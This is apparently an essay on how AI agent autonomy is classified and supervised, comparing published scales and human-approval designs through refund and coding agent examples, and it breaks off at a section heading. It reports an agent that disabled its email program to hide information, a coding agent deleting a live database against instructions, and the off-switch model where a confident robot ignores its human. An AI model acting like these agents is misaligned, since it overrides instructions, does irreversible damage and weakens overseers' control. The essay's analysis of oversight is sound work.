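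Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the driver with a "principal", usually the person or people directing the agent. At A.2 the agent automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it doesn't need oversight under any circumstances.

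They consider autonomy only one of four properties that matter for governing agents. The second is *efficacy*, or how much the agent can change in the world. They get it by combining the size of the agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in:

| Environment | No impact (the agent only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
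| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, a person has to turn the agent's output into a real effect, as when a doctor acts on a suggested diagnosis. Each efficacy level in the matrix can be calculated as impact + environment − 1, where impact is numbered 1 to 3 (constrained, intermediate, comprehensive) and so is environment (simulated, mediated, physical). An agent that can make only small changes in the physical world therefore gets the same score, E.3, as one that completely controls a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a rough guide and suggest that assessors might also consider speed or reversibility.

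The matrix has no obvious place for much of what software agents do. An agent that moves money through a bank's software, for example, needs no human go-between and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to compromise when they rate a tool-using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. They give it E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also act directly on other software.

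The third property, *goal complexity*, runs from GC.0 for no goal to GC.5 for an agent that can generate its own goals without limit. The fourth, *generality*, runs from G.0 for no ability in any domain to G.5 for every mental task that people can do.

The extra properties distinguish systems that have the same autonomy rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate both Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at A.3. But AlphaGo can affect only a game (E.1) and do only one thing (G.1), while Claude can work across several fields (G.3). A Waymo self-driving car has more autonomy (A.4) and efficacy (E.4) than either, but is less general than Claude.

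### Knowing when to hand over

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) presents the other scale based on driving. The paper is about when an AI teammate should refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic. Its scale has six levels, from L0, a factory arm that repeats fixed movements even if the part is missing, to L5, a farm-management system that revises its own long-term plans. L4 is full autonomy under constraints.

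The most distinctive step is from L2 to L3. An L2 agent does well-defined jobs alone, like Mirsky's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that maps and cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles. An L3 agent also has to detect when it needs a person and decide when to give control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

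*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to real agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and trying to break agents that had email accounts, access to a chat server, and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. One agent was trying to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program. It did not reliably check whether the sensitive information was gone. An agent that recognised its limits would have told its owner that it couldn't delete the email.

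Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, judged their agents to be at L2. On Mitchell and colleagues' table, the same agents would be in the last row, as fully autonomous, because they could write and run scripts and nobody had restricted their tools.

These agents did usually ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. But Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to ask at the right time, which frequent asking doesn't guarantee. An agent that reaches L3 may contact its user more often than it did at L2, because it now notices problems it used to miss. On Feng and colleagues' scale, that extra contact would, if anything, lower its level.

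Mirsky's step is also harder to check than a design setting such as an approval button. To find out whether an agent recognises its limits, a developer has to give it tasks beyond them and watch what it does.

### One coding agent on five scales

Consider an agent that adds features to a company's website. It plans the work, writes the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains a copy of the site. When its tests pass, it asks its user before publishing anything. None of these researchers classified this agent, but their definitions suggest the following answers:

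| Scale | What it counts | Where the agent falls | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Feng L4, approver | The user mainly approves publication |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of program flow | Last row of five, fully autonomous agent | The agent writes and runs new code |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Level 4 of 5, expert | The agent leads and the user gives guidance |
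| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence from the principal, and three other properties | A.3, E.2 to E.3, GC.4, G.2 | The agent does most of the work alone, but the user makes the critical decision |
| Mirsky | Independence, including knowing when to hand over | L2, or L3 if it recognises problems beyond it | A fixed question before publishing doesn't show that the agent knows its limits |

The efficacy score is a range because the agent works in something like a simulation until a person lets its code out.

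The answers differ because each scale measures different things about the agent. If the developer removed the question that comes before publishing, along with every other way for the user to help, the agent would move to Feng L5 but stay in the last row of Mitchell and colleagues' table. If the developer connected the sandbox to the live customer database, the agent's efficacy would rise, but its user would still be an approver. If a better model made the agent good at noticing bugs that it couldn't fix, the agent could rise from Mirsky's L2 to L3 without any change to its code or tools.

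The biggest disagreement is over whether this agent is fully autonomous. A company that banned fully autonomous agents would have to ban this one under Mitchell and colleagues' table, even though the agent can't change the real website without permission. The company could probably allow the agent under the definition in their introduction.

The level names can also be confusing, because some scales name the AI's role and others name the user's. For Morris and colleagues, a consultant is an AI that helps when asked, while a person runs the job. At Feng L3, the consultant is the user, who gives advice while the agent runs the job. A manager who allows staff to use "consultant-level" AI could be authorising a program that summarises documents or an agent that runs a project all afternoon.

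"Collaborator" is less misleading, since both sides collaborate, but it still refers to different parties. At Feng L2 it means the user, and at Morris and colleagues' level 3 it means the AI. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024), which presents a scale for AI in laboratories, also uses it for the AI, but at level 2.

That biomedical scale sets the level by the agent's weakest area. If an agent has Level 3 skills in running experiments but only Level 2 skills in reasoning and forming hypotheses, it is a Level 2 agent. In Liu and colleagues' risk framework, by contrast, a single top score puts an agent in the highest tier. Both rules are cautious, the first about overstating what an agent can do and the second about understating the harm it could cause. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell which rule produced it.

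### The case against a single number

Many of these problems would remain even if everyone adopted the same scale. Porter and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, list six faults in scales that give a system one overall level:

- They are rigid, because they bundle several characteristics into each level and have no place for a system that combines them differently.
- They lack detail. Carmakers already use labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get around uncertainty about where Level 3 begins.
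- They miss important features of AI agents, such as how loosely developers specified the agent's task and how well it adapts.
- Their wording is imprecise.
- They are easy to misuse. A company can play down a risky system as "just" Level 2, or oversell it, as with the name "Autopilot" for a car at SAE level 2.
- They are inconsistent between industries. A Level 3 car keeps a human in reserve to take control, while a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not.

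Better drafting could fix some of these problems. An international committee could, in principle, agree on what Level 3 means for cars and ships. Rigidity is a more basic problem, because real systems vary in more ways than five or six levels can describe. The coding agent has a lot of freedom inside its sandbox but none over what leaves it, and a single level can't show both.

Porter and colleagues instead score a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and draw the scores as a pattern on a chart. Two dimensions describe the system's design, two its functions, two its environment, and two its independence from human intervention and oversight. There are 6⁸ possible patterns, or about 1.7 million, enough to distinguish almost any two systems, so a pattern describes a system better than a level does. But it is harder to base a simple rule on patterns, because a company still has to decide which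 ones need a safety review. Porter and colleagues deliberately give no dimension priority, although users of the framework may.

An older objection is that levels encourage bad engineering. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, titled a section of *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". Its task force, which was studying drones and other unmanned vehicles, had reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the Department of Defense (DoD) had paid for and concluded that the studies did not help designers much.

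The task force thought that military planners had misread Sheridan's levels. The levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. Planners had turned them into a development plan, in which a vehicle had one level and engineers worked up to the next. But a mission involves many functions, some running at the same time, and the division of work between person and machine can differ between them and change during the mission. For example, a drone might take off and land by itself while a person decides what it should look at.

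According to the Defense Science Board, focusing on levels of autonomy led engineers to build clever functions but neglect the interfaces that showed operators what the machine was doing. The resulting systems were brittle, lacked operators' trust, and needed extra staff to compensate. The task force proposed that designers instead ask who is using the system (from a vehicle's pilot to a mission's commander), how the work is divided at each stage, and what they give up for each gain.

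Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues, because they define levels by the user's role and pay close attention to the interface. But the point about time still applies. The user of the coding agent might spend ten minutes on Monday arguing over its plan, like a consultant, and only approve the result on Tuesday.

The third objection is to the idea that autonomy and human control trade off. Mitchell and colleagues write that "the more autonomous the system, the more we cede human control", and each row of their table divides control between people and the system. According to Morris and colleagues, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation is not a zero-sum game, and that a highly automated system can also give people a high level of control.

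The coding agent shows how both claims could be right. Its user gives up control over individual lines of code, which the agent writes faster than anyone could approve them. But the user might get a preview of the finished site, a list of changes, the option to reject any of them, and a button that restores yesterday's version. That is more control over the result than many people have when they write the code themselves and publish it in a hurry. So more automation reduces the user's control over the steps, but whether it also reduces their control over the outcome depends on what else the developer builds.

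A single scale from "human does everything" to "fully autonomous AI", however, does not record those extra controls. Morris and colleagues consider Shneiderman's view compatible with their own because they think in terms of styles of partnership. But their scale has the same two ends, so adding the preview and the restore button would not change a system's level.

### Shared words and a second axis

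The main argument for levels is that people need a common language. Morris and colleagues say that the driving levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress on self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues cite those levels as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Even Porter and colleagues accept that levels have helped different groups compare systems and discuss how to divide work between people and machines.

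Some US states have used the driving levels in legislation. But Porter and colleagues note that when the UK Parliament debated what became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, a government minister said the levels lacked the precision needed for technical standards.

A common language also requires people to use the same words in the same way. Feng and colleagues' levels are the most promising candidate because others, including Liu and colleagues, have started to adopt them. But the meanings have begun to change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, by Safin and Balta, adapts the five levels for public offices and other regulated workplaces. Its L5 agent runs by itself while a person monitors it, can intervene and reviews the exceptions it flags. That person has more to do than the observer in Feng and colleagues' L5, who can only read logs and switch the agent off.

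Safin and Balta also offer a partial answer to the objections, which is to keep the levels but add a second scale. Autonomy goes on one axis and agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect, on the other. Agency has five levels of its own:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a sandbox.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
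4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or official filings.

The second axis separates agents that would rank equally on a single autonomy scale. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent continuously scans new laws and posts summaries for staff. In another, an agent completes a whole procurement process, changing official records at every step. Both have high autonomy, but the worst the first can do is post a bad summary. A third agent changes official records only when an official tells it to. It would rank below the law-scanning agent on autonomy, although it can do more damage.

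Safin and Balta treat the two axes as separate properties, but argue that designers can't choose them independently. When an agent runs with less supervision, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so its developers should limit it to actions the model can handle reliably alone. When people supervise more closely, the agent can safely have more powerful tools. They illustrate this with curves that join equally workable combinations, but the curves are a sketch and aren't based on data.

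A second axis is less help with the Defense Science Board's point that the division of work changes during a job. The coding agent's autonomy is L4 on Safin and Balta's version of the scale. Its agency is L2 while it works in the sandbox, but L4 or L5 when it publishes, depending on how easily the company can restore the old site. An assessor who recorded only the agency level in the sandbox would miss the risky step, and recording only the level at publication might lead to a demand for close supervision of hours of harmless work.

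## Approval of actions versus execution within limits

A coding agent that works freely in its sandbox but asks before publishing has two kinds of permission. Somebody authorized a whole class of actions in the sandbox once, in advance. A person must also review and approve each change before the agent publishes it.

An agent may need a person's approval to publish but have bounded autonomy inside a sandbox. Bounded autonomy means that the agent acts without approval for each step, within operating limits it can't change. Those limits may cover tools, data, spending, times or places. People supervise by setting the limits, responding to alerts and reviewing the work later.

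Someone who approves an action can look at the facts of the case, while someone who sets a limit has to judge cases that haven't come up yet. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI agents that write, defend and attack software, Ghanem (2026) attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to people using the term differently, some to mean approval and others to mean limits.

### A refund agent designed in two ways

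Suppose an online shop receives about 60 refund requests a day. Its agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the returns policy and works out how much to refund. It can send money through the shop's payment provider.

Under per-step approval, the agent prepares each refund and shows a clerk the order, the amount and the reason. The money moves only when the clerk clicks "approve". At two minutes a request, this takes the clerk two hours a day, and no refunds go out when the clerk is ill.

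Under bounded autonomy, the owner lets the agent send up to 50 refunds a day, of up to 200 dollars each, without asking anyone. The agent can't raise either limit. If a refund would exceed one of them, the agent escalates by leaving the request for the clerk. The owner gets an alert when the agent reaches 40 refunds in a day, and checks a sample of the week's refunds every Friday.

The limits cap the agent's payouts at 50 × 200 = 10,000 dollars a day. A fault that goes unnoticed for *d* days can cost up to 10,000 × *d* dollars, or 70,000 dollars in a week. The worst case therefore depends on how often the owner checks as well as on the limits. Per-step approval has no such cap unless the shop adds one, because a careless clerk can approve a refund of 5,000 dollars.

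However, a refund within the limit can still be wrong. If a customer claims 150 dollars for a coat they never sent back, the agent can pay without breaking a rule. A clerk looking at the order might notice, though how often clerks do is a separate question. Meanwhile, a customer with an obviously valid claim for 240 dollars has to wait for approval because the amount is over the limit.

The two designs also make different people responsible for mistakes. Ghanem distinguishes an operator, who performs or approves single actions, from a supervisor, who adjusts the limits, watches the agent and can halt it. An accountable owner above both sets the policy and answers for the results. Under per-step approval, the clerk is an operator and has approved every refund. Under bounded autonomy, nobody approved the refund for the coat, so responsibility falls on whoever let the agent pay without proof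 of return. *Separating Capability from Permission* similarly argues that when agents don't need approval for single actions, their failures come more often from bad design or specification than from slips in execution.

The shop can also switch between the designs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent tested under assumptions about market volatility. If a crash makes those assumptions false, the agent's authority should shrink even though its model and tools haven't changed. It might get smaller trading limits, need approval for every trade, or only make recommendations. When conditions recover, its authority can grow again, but never past a ceiling set by the person or organisation it acts for. The shop might restrict its refund agent in the same way after a product recall, when requests triple and many look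 unfamiliar.

### Before or after the effect

Approval and later review are not the only options. People can supervise the refund agent in at least four ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing:

| Control | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step approval | Approves every refund | No refund goes out |
| Checkpoint approval | Approves refunds above 200 dollars | Small refunds go out and large ones wait |
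| Veto window | Has an hour to stop each refund | Every refund goes out after an hour |
| Review afterwards | Checks a sample on Friday | Every refund has already gone out |

Checkpoint approval often comes with bounded autonomy. If the owner sets a limit of 200 dollars and has the agent ask about larger claims, the limit is also a checkpoint. If the owner has the agent reject larger claims instead, there is no checkpoint. Feng and colleagues would probably put the agent that asks at Feng L4. The agent that rejects is at Feng L5 if it has no other way to involve its user, even though it can do less than the agent that asks.

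A veto window puts the clerk on the loop, meaning that the agent's action goes ahead unless the clerk stops it. This is closer to bounded autonomy than to approval. A one-hour window is too short for a refund that the agent prepares at three in the morning, because the clerk may not see it in time, but a longer window makes customers wait.

Review afterwards can help the shop recover some of the money and show the owner that the limits are wrong, but it can't prevent a mistake. Suppose the agent sends 300 refunds in a week, 15 of them wrong, and the owner checks 20 at random. The sample has about a 65% chance of containing at least one wrong refund, so the owner has a fair chance of learning that there is a problem but will usually miss most of the mistakes. Ghanem combines several of these controls for agents with bounded autonomy. A person can veto or halt actions as they happen, and audits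 a sample later.

Conditions can change between the approval of an action and its execution. Shajari gives the example of a trade that waits in a queue after the system has authorised it. While it waits, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, but a program that treats the queued trade as settled will still carry it out. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and checking the number again just before the trade takes effect. A trade authorised under version 41 then fails if the current version is 42.

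Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, but the shop could have the same problem. If a clerk approves a refund at nine, the customer's bank reverses the original payment at ten, and the agent sends the refund at eleven, the customer gets the money back twice. Approving an action before it takes effect is therefore safest when the system checks that the facts haven't changed since the approval.

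### Which number means what

Scales differ in where they put the step from human approval to bounded autonomy. People sometimes place it between levels 3 and 4, which fits some scales reasonably well, but others put it lower.

One scale that fits the distinction between approval of actions and execution within limits is in *Separating Capability from Permission*, by a team at ExxonMobil. At level A3 of allowed autonomy, people must approve an agent's actions, or be able to reverse them or limit the damage. At A4, people set the goal, success criteria and fixed constraints in advance, and don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones.

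The company keeps one of its own agents at A3 although the agent is capable of A4. The agent finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The person approves actions at checkpoints rather than at every step, so even in this case it is a little too simple to describe level 3 as human approval.

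Ghanem distinguishes L2, where a person approves each action, from L3, where the agent acts inside an "action envelope" that people have authorised in advance. Actions inside the envelope should be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), a proposal from the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, defines Level 1 as a human approving each action, Level 2 as a human approving a whole plan, and Level 3 as the agent acting freely within boundaries. One example of Level 3 is an agent that can approve expenses of up to 1,000 dollars but must escalate larger ones.

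| Scale | Approval | Execution within limits | What level 3 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | A3 | A4 | Action under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3, for critical decisions only | A.4 | Mostly independent work |
| Ghanem | L2 | L3 | Bounded autonomy |
| Reavis | Level 1 for each action, Level 2 for a plan | Level 3 | Action within boundaries |
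| Feng and colleagues | Feng L1 for each action, Feng L4 for consequential ones | No single level | Consultation |

The level number for approved action differs partly because the scales begin at different numbers and have different numbers of levels below it. The ExxonMobil team's scale begins at 1 and has two levels for agents that only help a person do the work, so approved action starts at level 3. Ghanem's scale also has two levels below approved action but begins at 0, so approved action is level 2. Reavis's scale begins at 0 and has only one level below approved action, which is therefore level 1.

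The levels defined by Feng and colleagues describe the user's role rather than the form of permission, so they don't fit the pattern. Their step from L3 to L4 replaces consultation with approval of consequential actions, so it isn't a step from approval to limits. Operating limits can exist at any of the five levels, since even an agent that asks before every step may have access to only one folder.

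If the shop asks a supplier for a level 3 agent and means A3, but the supplier follows Ghanem, the shop may get an agent that sends money without approval. A contract that required "approval before every refund" would be clearer.

### Levels 3 and 4 in cars

The driving levels are probably one reason people expect an important change between levels 3 and 4. The current version is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016.

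Level 3 and Level 4 systems drive only in the conditions their makers designed them for, which J3016 calls the *operational design domain*. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of freeway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

At Level 3 of driving automation, the person who must be ready to take over is called the "fallback-ready user". *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE International, 2021), the international edition of J3016, describes a system that drives in dense freeway traffic but needs a human driver when the traffic clears. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the fallback-ready user must respond to a request in time and decide whether and how to make the car safe. If they don't respond, the car may stop in its lane.

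At Level 4, the system has to make the car safe by itself. When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, it brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, for example by stopping on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights on. Level 5 removes the restriction to a domain. ISO/SAE International gives the example of an owner sending a car to an airport to collect several family members.

Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems differ in who has to make the car safe when something goes wrong. Nobody approves individual manoeuvres at either level, and a system can have a restricted domain at both, so the driving levels don't support the idea that Level 3 means approval and Level 4 means limits.

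Alerts also don't show whether a system is Level 3 or Level 4. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision of J3016 recognizes that a Level 3 system may handle some failures automatically and a Level 4 system may send alerts to people in the car. A more useful test, from Newly Possible, is whether the system needs a person to drive "to maintain safety" or "to reach your destination". In the second case, if nobody responds to the request, the passengers stay safe but arrive late.

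Even for cars, it is hard to say what counts as a safe stop. Under J3016, the minimal risk condition can depend on how the driving system has failed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published the objection that if a safe stop is whatever the system can manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves one. Such a system would count as Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear.

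The proposed solution is to distinguish the stop the system can achieve from the stop people should expect of a working system in that car on that road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best any system could do, so the two stops are the same. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may again be able only to stop in its lane. But the car could still have reached the shoulder with a working system, so the driving system has failed.

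### What is a safe stop for software?

The test about safety and destinations also works well for software agents. The refund agent needs the clerk to finish a job it has escalated, but not to keep the shop safe. If it escalates a claim for 240 dollars after the clerk has gone home, the customer waits until morning and nothing else goes wrong.

Software agents can often wait longer for a person than cars can. A car at full speed may need a person's help within seconds, while a refund can wait overnight. An agent that defends a computer network during an attack is an exception, because it may have to act immediately. Ghanem suggests letting such an agent block a suspicious connection without approval, but making the block expire automatically so that a mistaken one ends even if nobody reviews it.

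Two other ideas in J3016 have counterparts in the scales for agents. J3016 assigns a level to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can have several levels. It also defines the user's role by the system's design, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system can work properly, whereas an operating limit, such as 200 dollars, sets what the agent has permission to do. The refund agent may be within its limit when it receives a message in a language it handles badly or a claim under an unfamiliar consumer law. A developer who sets limits on money still has to decide which requests the agent is competent to handle and how it will recognise the others.

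The safe stop is the hardest part to transfer. Suppose an agent is converting the shop's 100,000 customer records to a new format and hits a time limit after 40,000. Neither the old software nor the new software can read all the records at that point, so stopping there may do more harm than finishing or never starting.

Databases have a partial solution called a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops partway through, the database returns to its earlier state. But a very large conversion may not fit into one transaction, and the database can't take back an email or a payment. For example, if the refund agent sends the money but stops before marking the order as refunded, the next person to look at the order may pay again. The shop could prevent this by giving each refund a unique number before any money moves, so that the payment provider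 rejects the second attempt.

The distinction between attainable and expected stops also applies here. Before the conversion begins, the developer can decide that the only acceptable places to stop are with the records all unconverted or all converted. An agent that can't reach either state because the server has lost power isn't at fault, but one that can't because it has forgotten which records it converted has failed, even if stopping was the best it could do by then.

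Sometimes the system around an agent has to provide the safe state. Ghanem recalls a 2025 incident in which a coding agent with no safe stop of its own deleted a company's live database, although people had told it not to change anything. The platform recovered the data from a snapshot.

Level 5 has no obvious counterpart in software. A Level 5 car has no restricted domain, so it can drive wherever a person could. But every software agent has some set of tools and accounts, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a refund agent to work "anywhere".

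### Bounded autonomy before AI agents

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term "bounded autonomy" slightly differently. *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen's closing chapter in a book on military AI, models the term on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality from the 1940s and 1950s. Simon observed that people have too little memory and attention to work out the best choice in a complicated situation, so they build a simplified model of it and behave rationally within that model.

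Schraagen thinks something similar is true of machines. The starting point is a strict definition from Kaber (2018), under which an autonomous agent must meet three conditions:

- It can keep functioning in its environment (viability).
- It can work without help from others (independence).
- It can set its own goals and strategy (self-governance).

Kaber considers an agent that can't govern itself to be automated rather than autonomous. Under Schraagen's looser conditions, a machine can be boundedly autonomous even if it functions only for a short time, depends on settings people chose earlier, and pursues goals people gave it.

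Bounded autonomy in this sense is partly a claim that no current system can cope with the full variety of the real world. The refund agent's 200-dollar limit, by contrast, is a decision about what the agent may do, and it would apply however capable the agent was. Schraagen also considers decisions of this kind, and separates "mission autonomy", which covers the tasks and constraints that people set, from "platform autonomy", which is what the machine does on its own within them.

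The clearest example of execution within limits is a gun system that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Engineers developed such systems in the 1970s without any AI. Operators set minimum and maximum values for a target's speed and angle of approach and switch the system on. It then finds, tracks and fires at anything that matches, including a friendly aircraft. People can watch it and switch it off.

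Schraagen discusses the philosopher Linda Eggert's objection that having control before switching on a weapon doesn't mean people need no control afterwards. Someone may have chosen the type of target beforehand, but the machine chooses the particular target later, and it may not be clear why it chose that one. Schraagen replies that people can still intervene with many systems, and that if a machine's choices don't match what people intended, better testing should have revealed this before anyone used it.

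The reply works best when the limits describe the task almost completely, as speed and angle do for a missile. It is weaker for the refund agent, because a limit of 200 dollars allows bad refunds as well as good ones, and the agent still has to decide which ones to grant. The shop could test the agent on thousands of old requests and still not know how it will respond to a new kind of lie. This is a good reason to keep alerts and later review even when the limits are sound.

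### Hard cases

Approval of a whole plan seems to be halfway between the two arrangements. Reavis gives it its own level and uses the example of an agent that reorganises a codebase. A person approves the plan, and the agent then makes dozens of changes without asking again. Reavis adds that the agent must keep to the plan and people need to be able to follow its progress, pause it and restore an earlier state.

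Whether this counts as approval of actions depends on how much the plan specifies. If the refund agent presents a list of 43 customers, with an amount and a reason for each, the clerk who approves it has approved 43 actions in one click, even if they didn't read every entry. If the plan is "refund everyone whose parcel was late last week", the clerk has approved a rule. The agent still has to decide which parcels were late and how much to pay, so it has bounded autonomy for one job, with the plan as its limit. A practical test is whether the clerk could list exactly which payments will follow from the click.

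Another AI system might also approve actions. Suppose a second agent must approve every refund before it is paid. Feng and colleagues allow an AI agent to be a user, so if this checker also issues the requests, the refund agent has an approver as they define the term. But the shop's owner has given permission only once, for any refund the checker accepts. For the owner, the pair of agents has bounded autonomy, and the checker is one of its limits.

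A checker can still be worth having, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Ghanem adapts a formula from research on software reliability to show why. For a request *x*, let *b(x)* be the probability that the refund agent gets it wrong, and *t(x)* the probability that the checker misses the error. If the two make their errors independently on any given request, the share of requests that end in an undetected error is

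E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E means the average over all requests. The covariance, Cov, is positive when requests that confuse one agent also tend to confuse the other.

Suppose the refund agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the checker misses 10% of errors that somebody else planted as a test. The owner might expect 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of refunds to be wrong and undetected. But if both agents use the same model, the checker might miss 60% of the refund agent's own errors, and the true figure would be 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. Ghanem calls the ratio of the true figure to the expected one, here 6, the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker caught the refund agent's errors as often as it caught planted ones.

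The numbers here are invented, and Ghanem only hypothesizes that agents based on the same model fail together across building, defending and testing software. As some related evidence, Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different language models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Human reviewers can lose their independence too, particularly if they read the agent's answer before forming their own. So replacing the clerk with a checker changes who gives permission, but we can't tell from that change alone whether the checking got better or worse.

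The last case is an agent with no user involvement in a sealed simulation, such as a copy of the refund agent that handles invented customers and pays them pretend money. Nobody approves its actions, and it cannot ask for help. Feng and colleagues would put it at Feng L5, which they call fully autonomous. It also has extremely tight operating limits, because none of its actions can reach a real bank account. Bounded autonomy is therefore compatible with full autonomy if that means no user involvement, but not if it means no fixed limits.

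How much autonomy an agent can have in a simulation depends on what would happen if the isolation failed. Ghanem would let an agent run without human involvement when it feeds random inputs to an isolated program to see whether the program crashes. An agent that writes and runs working attacks against an isolated copy of a system gets one level less autonomy, and it needs a blocked network connection and somebody with the authority to halt it. If the same agent targets live systems, a person has to authorise each target.

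## What human approval catches

Every approval request takes up somebody's time, but it prevents harm only if the agent has proposed something wrong and the person notices. Whether asking is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much damage its mistakes would do, and how many of them people actually stop. Researchers have begun to measure that last number, and most of the results are discouraging.

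### When asking is worth it

Suppose an agent has prepared an action and can either carry it out or ask a reviewer to approve it. The comparison needs six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the action is right.
- *b* is the benefit of a right action.
- *h* is the harm from a wrong one.
- *d* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
- *f* is the share of right actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake.
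- *c* is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the average result is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*

If it asks, the reviewer stops some wrong actions and some right ones, and the question itself costs something:

*p*(1 − *f*)*b* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*h* − *c*

Subtracting one from the other shows that asking pays when

(1 − *p*)*dh* > *c* + *pfb*

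The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents on average, and the right side is the burden of asking plus the benefit lost when the reviewer mistakenly refuses.

Whether human approval is worth its cost depends on how many wrong actions the reviewer stops and how much harm those actions would do. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time, a wrong action costs $50, each approval request costs $0.50, and the reviewer never refuses a right action. A reviewer who stops 90% of wrong actions prevents 0.02 × 0.9 × $50 = $0.90 of harm per request on average, which is more than the request costs. A reviewer who stops only 30% prevents $0.30, a net loss of $0.20 per request. But if a wrong action costs $10,000, even the second reviewer prevents $60 of harm per request.

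Mistaken refusals can also make a good reviewer too expensive. If right actions are worth 20 dollars each and the reviewer refuses 5% of them, the lost benefit is 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.98 dollars per question, more than the 0.90 dollars of harm that the 90% reviewer prevents.

The biggest simplification is that *d* stays the same however many questions the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system's reviewer may be clicking "approve" automatically by the three-hundredth request and miss the one that matters, even though that system looks safer. If attention runs out this way, each extra question does more harm than *c* measures, because it also makes the reviewer worse at answering the others.

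### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent can also drop the action. Eric Horvitz included this option in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), an early paper on when software should act for its user. His example was LookOut, a program that read email and helped put appointments in a calendar. The program estimated the probability that the user wanted its help, and Horvitz derived two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask the user between the two, and act above the upper one.

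The same invented numbers give thresholds for *p*, if a right action is worth 10 dollars and a wrong one costs 50:

| Wrong actions the reviewer stops | Do nothing | Ask | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | *p* below 0.37 | 0.37 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 30% | *p* below 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.97 | above 0.97 |
| 5% | *p* below 0.83 | Never | above 0.83 |

As the reviewer stops fewer wrong actions, the range in which the agent should ask for approval shrinks from both ends. With a reviewer who stops 5% of them, the range disappears. An agent that is too unreliable to act alone is then also too unreliable to act with that reviewer's approval, so it should do nothing.

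Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied a related choice in *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical model of a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. It doesn't know *U*, the value of the action to the person, which may be negative. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Waiting is then never worse than the robot deciding for itself, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative.

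The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain, since the person can't tell it anything useful. It can also disappear if the person makes mistakes. If the robot is fairly confident, even a fairly small rate of mistakes is enough that it does better by ignoring the person.

Someone who rubber-stamps every request has *d* = 0 and *f* = 0. A developer can still force an agent to ask this person for approval, but the result will be the same as if the agent had acted immediately.

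### What an approval rate can and can't show

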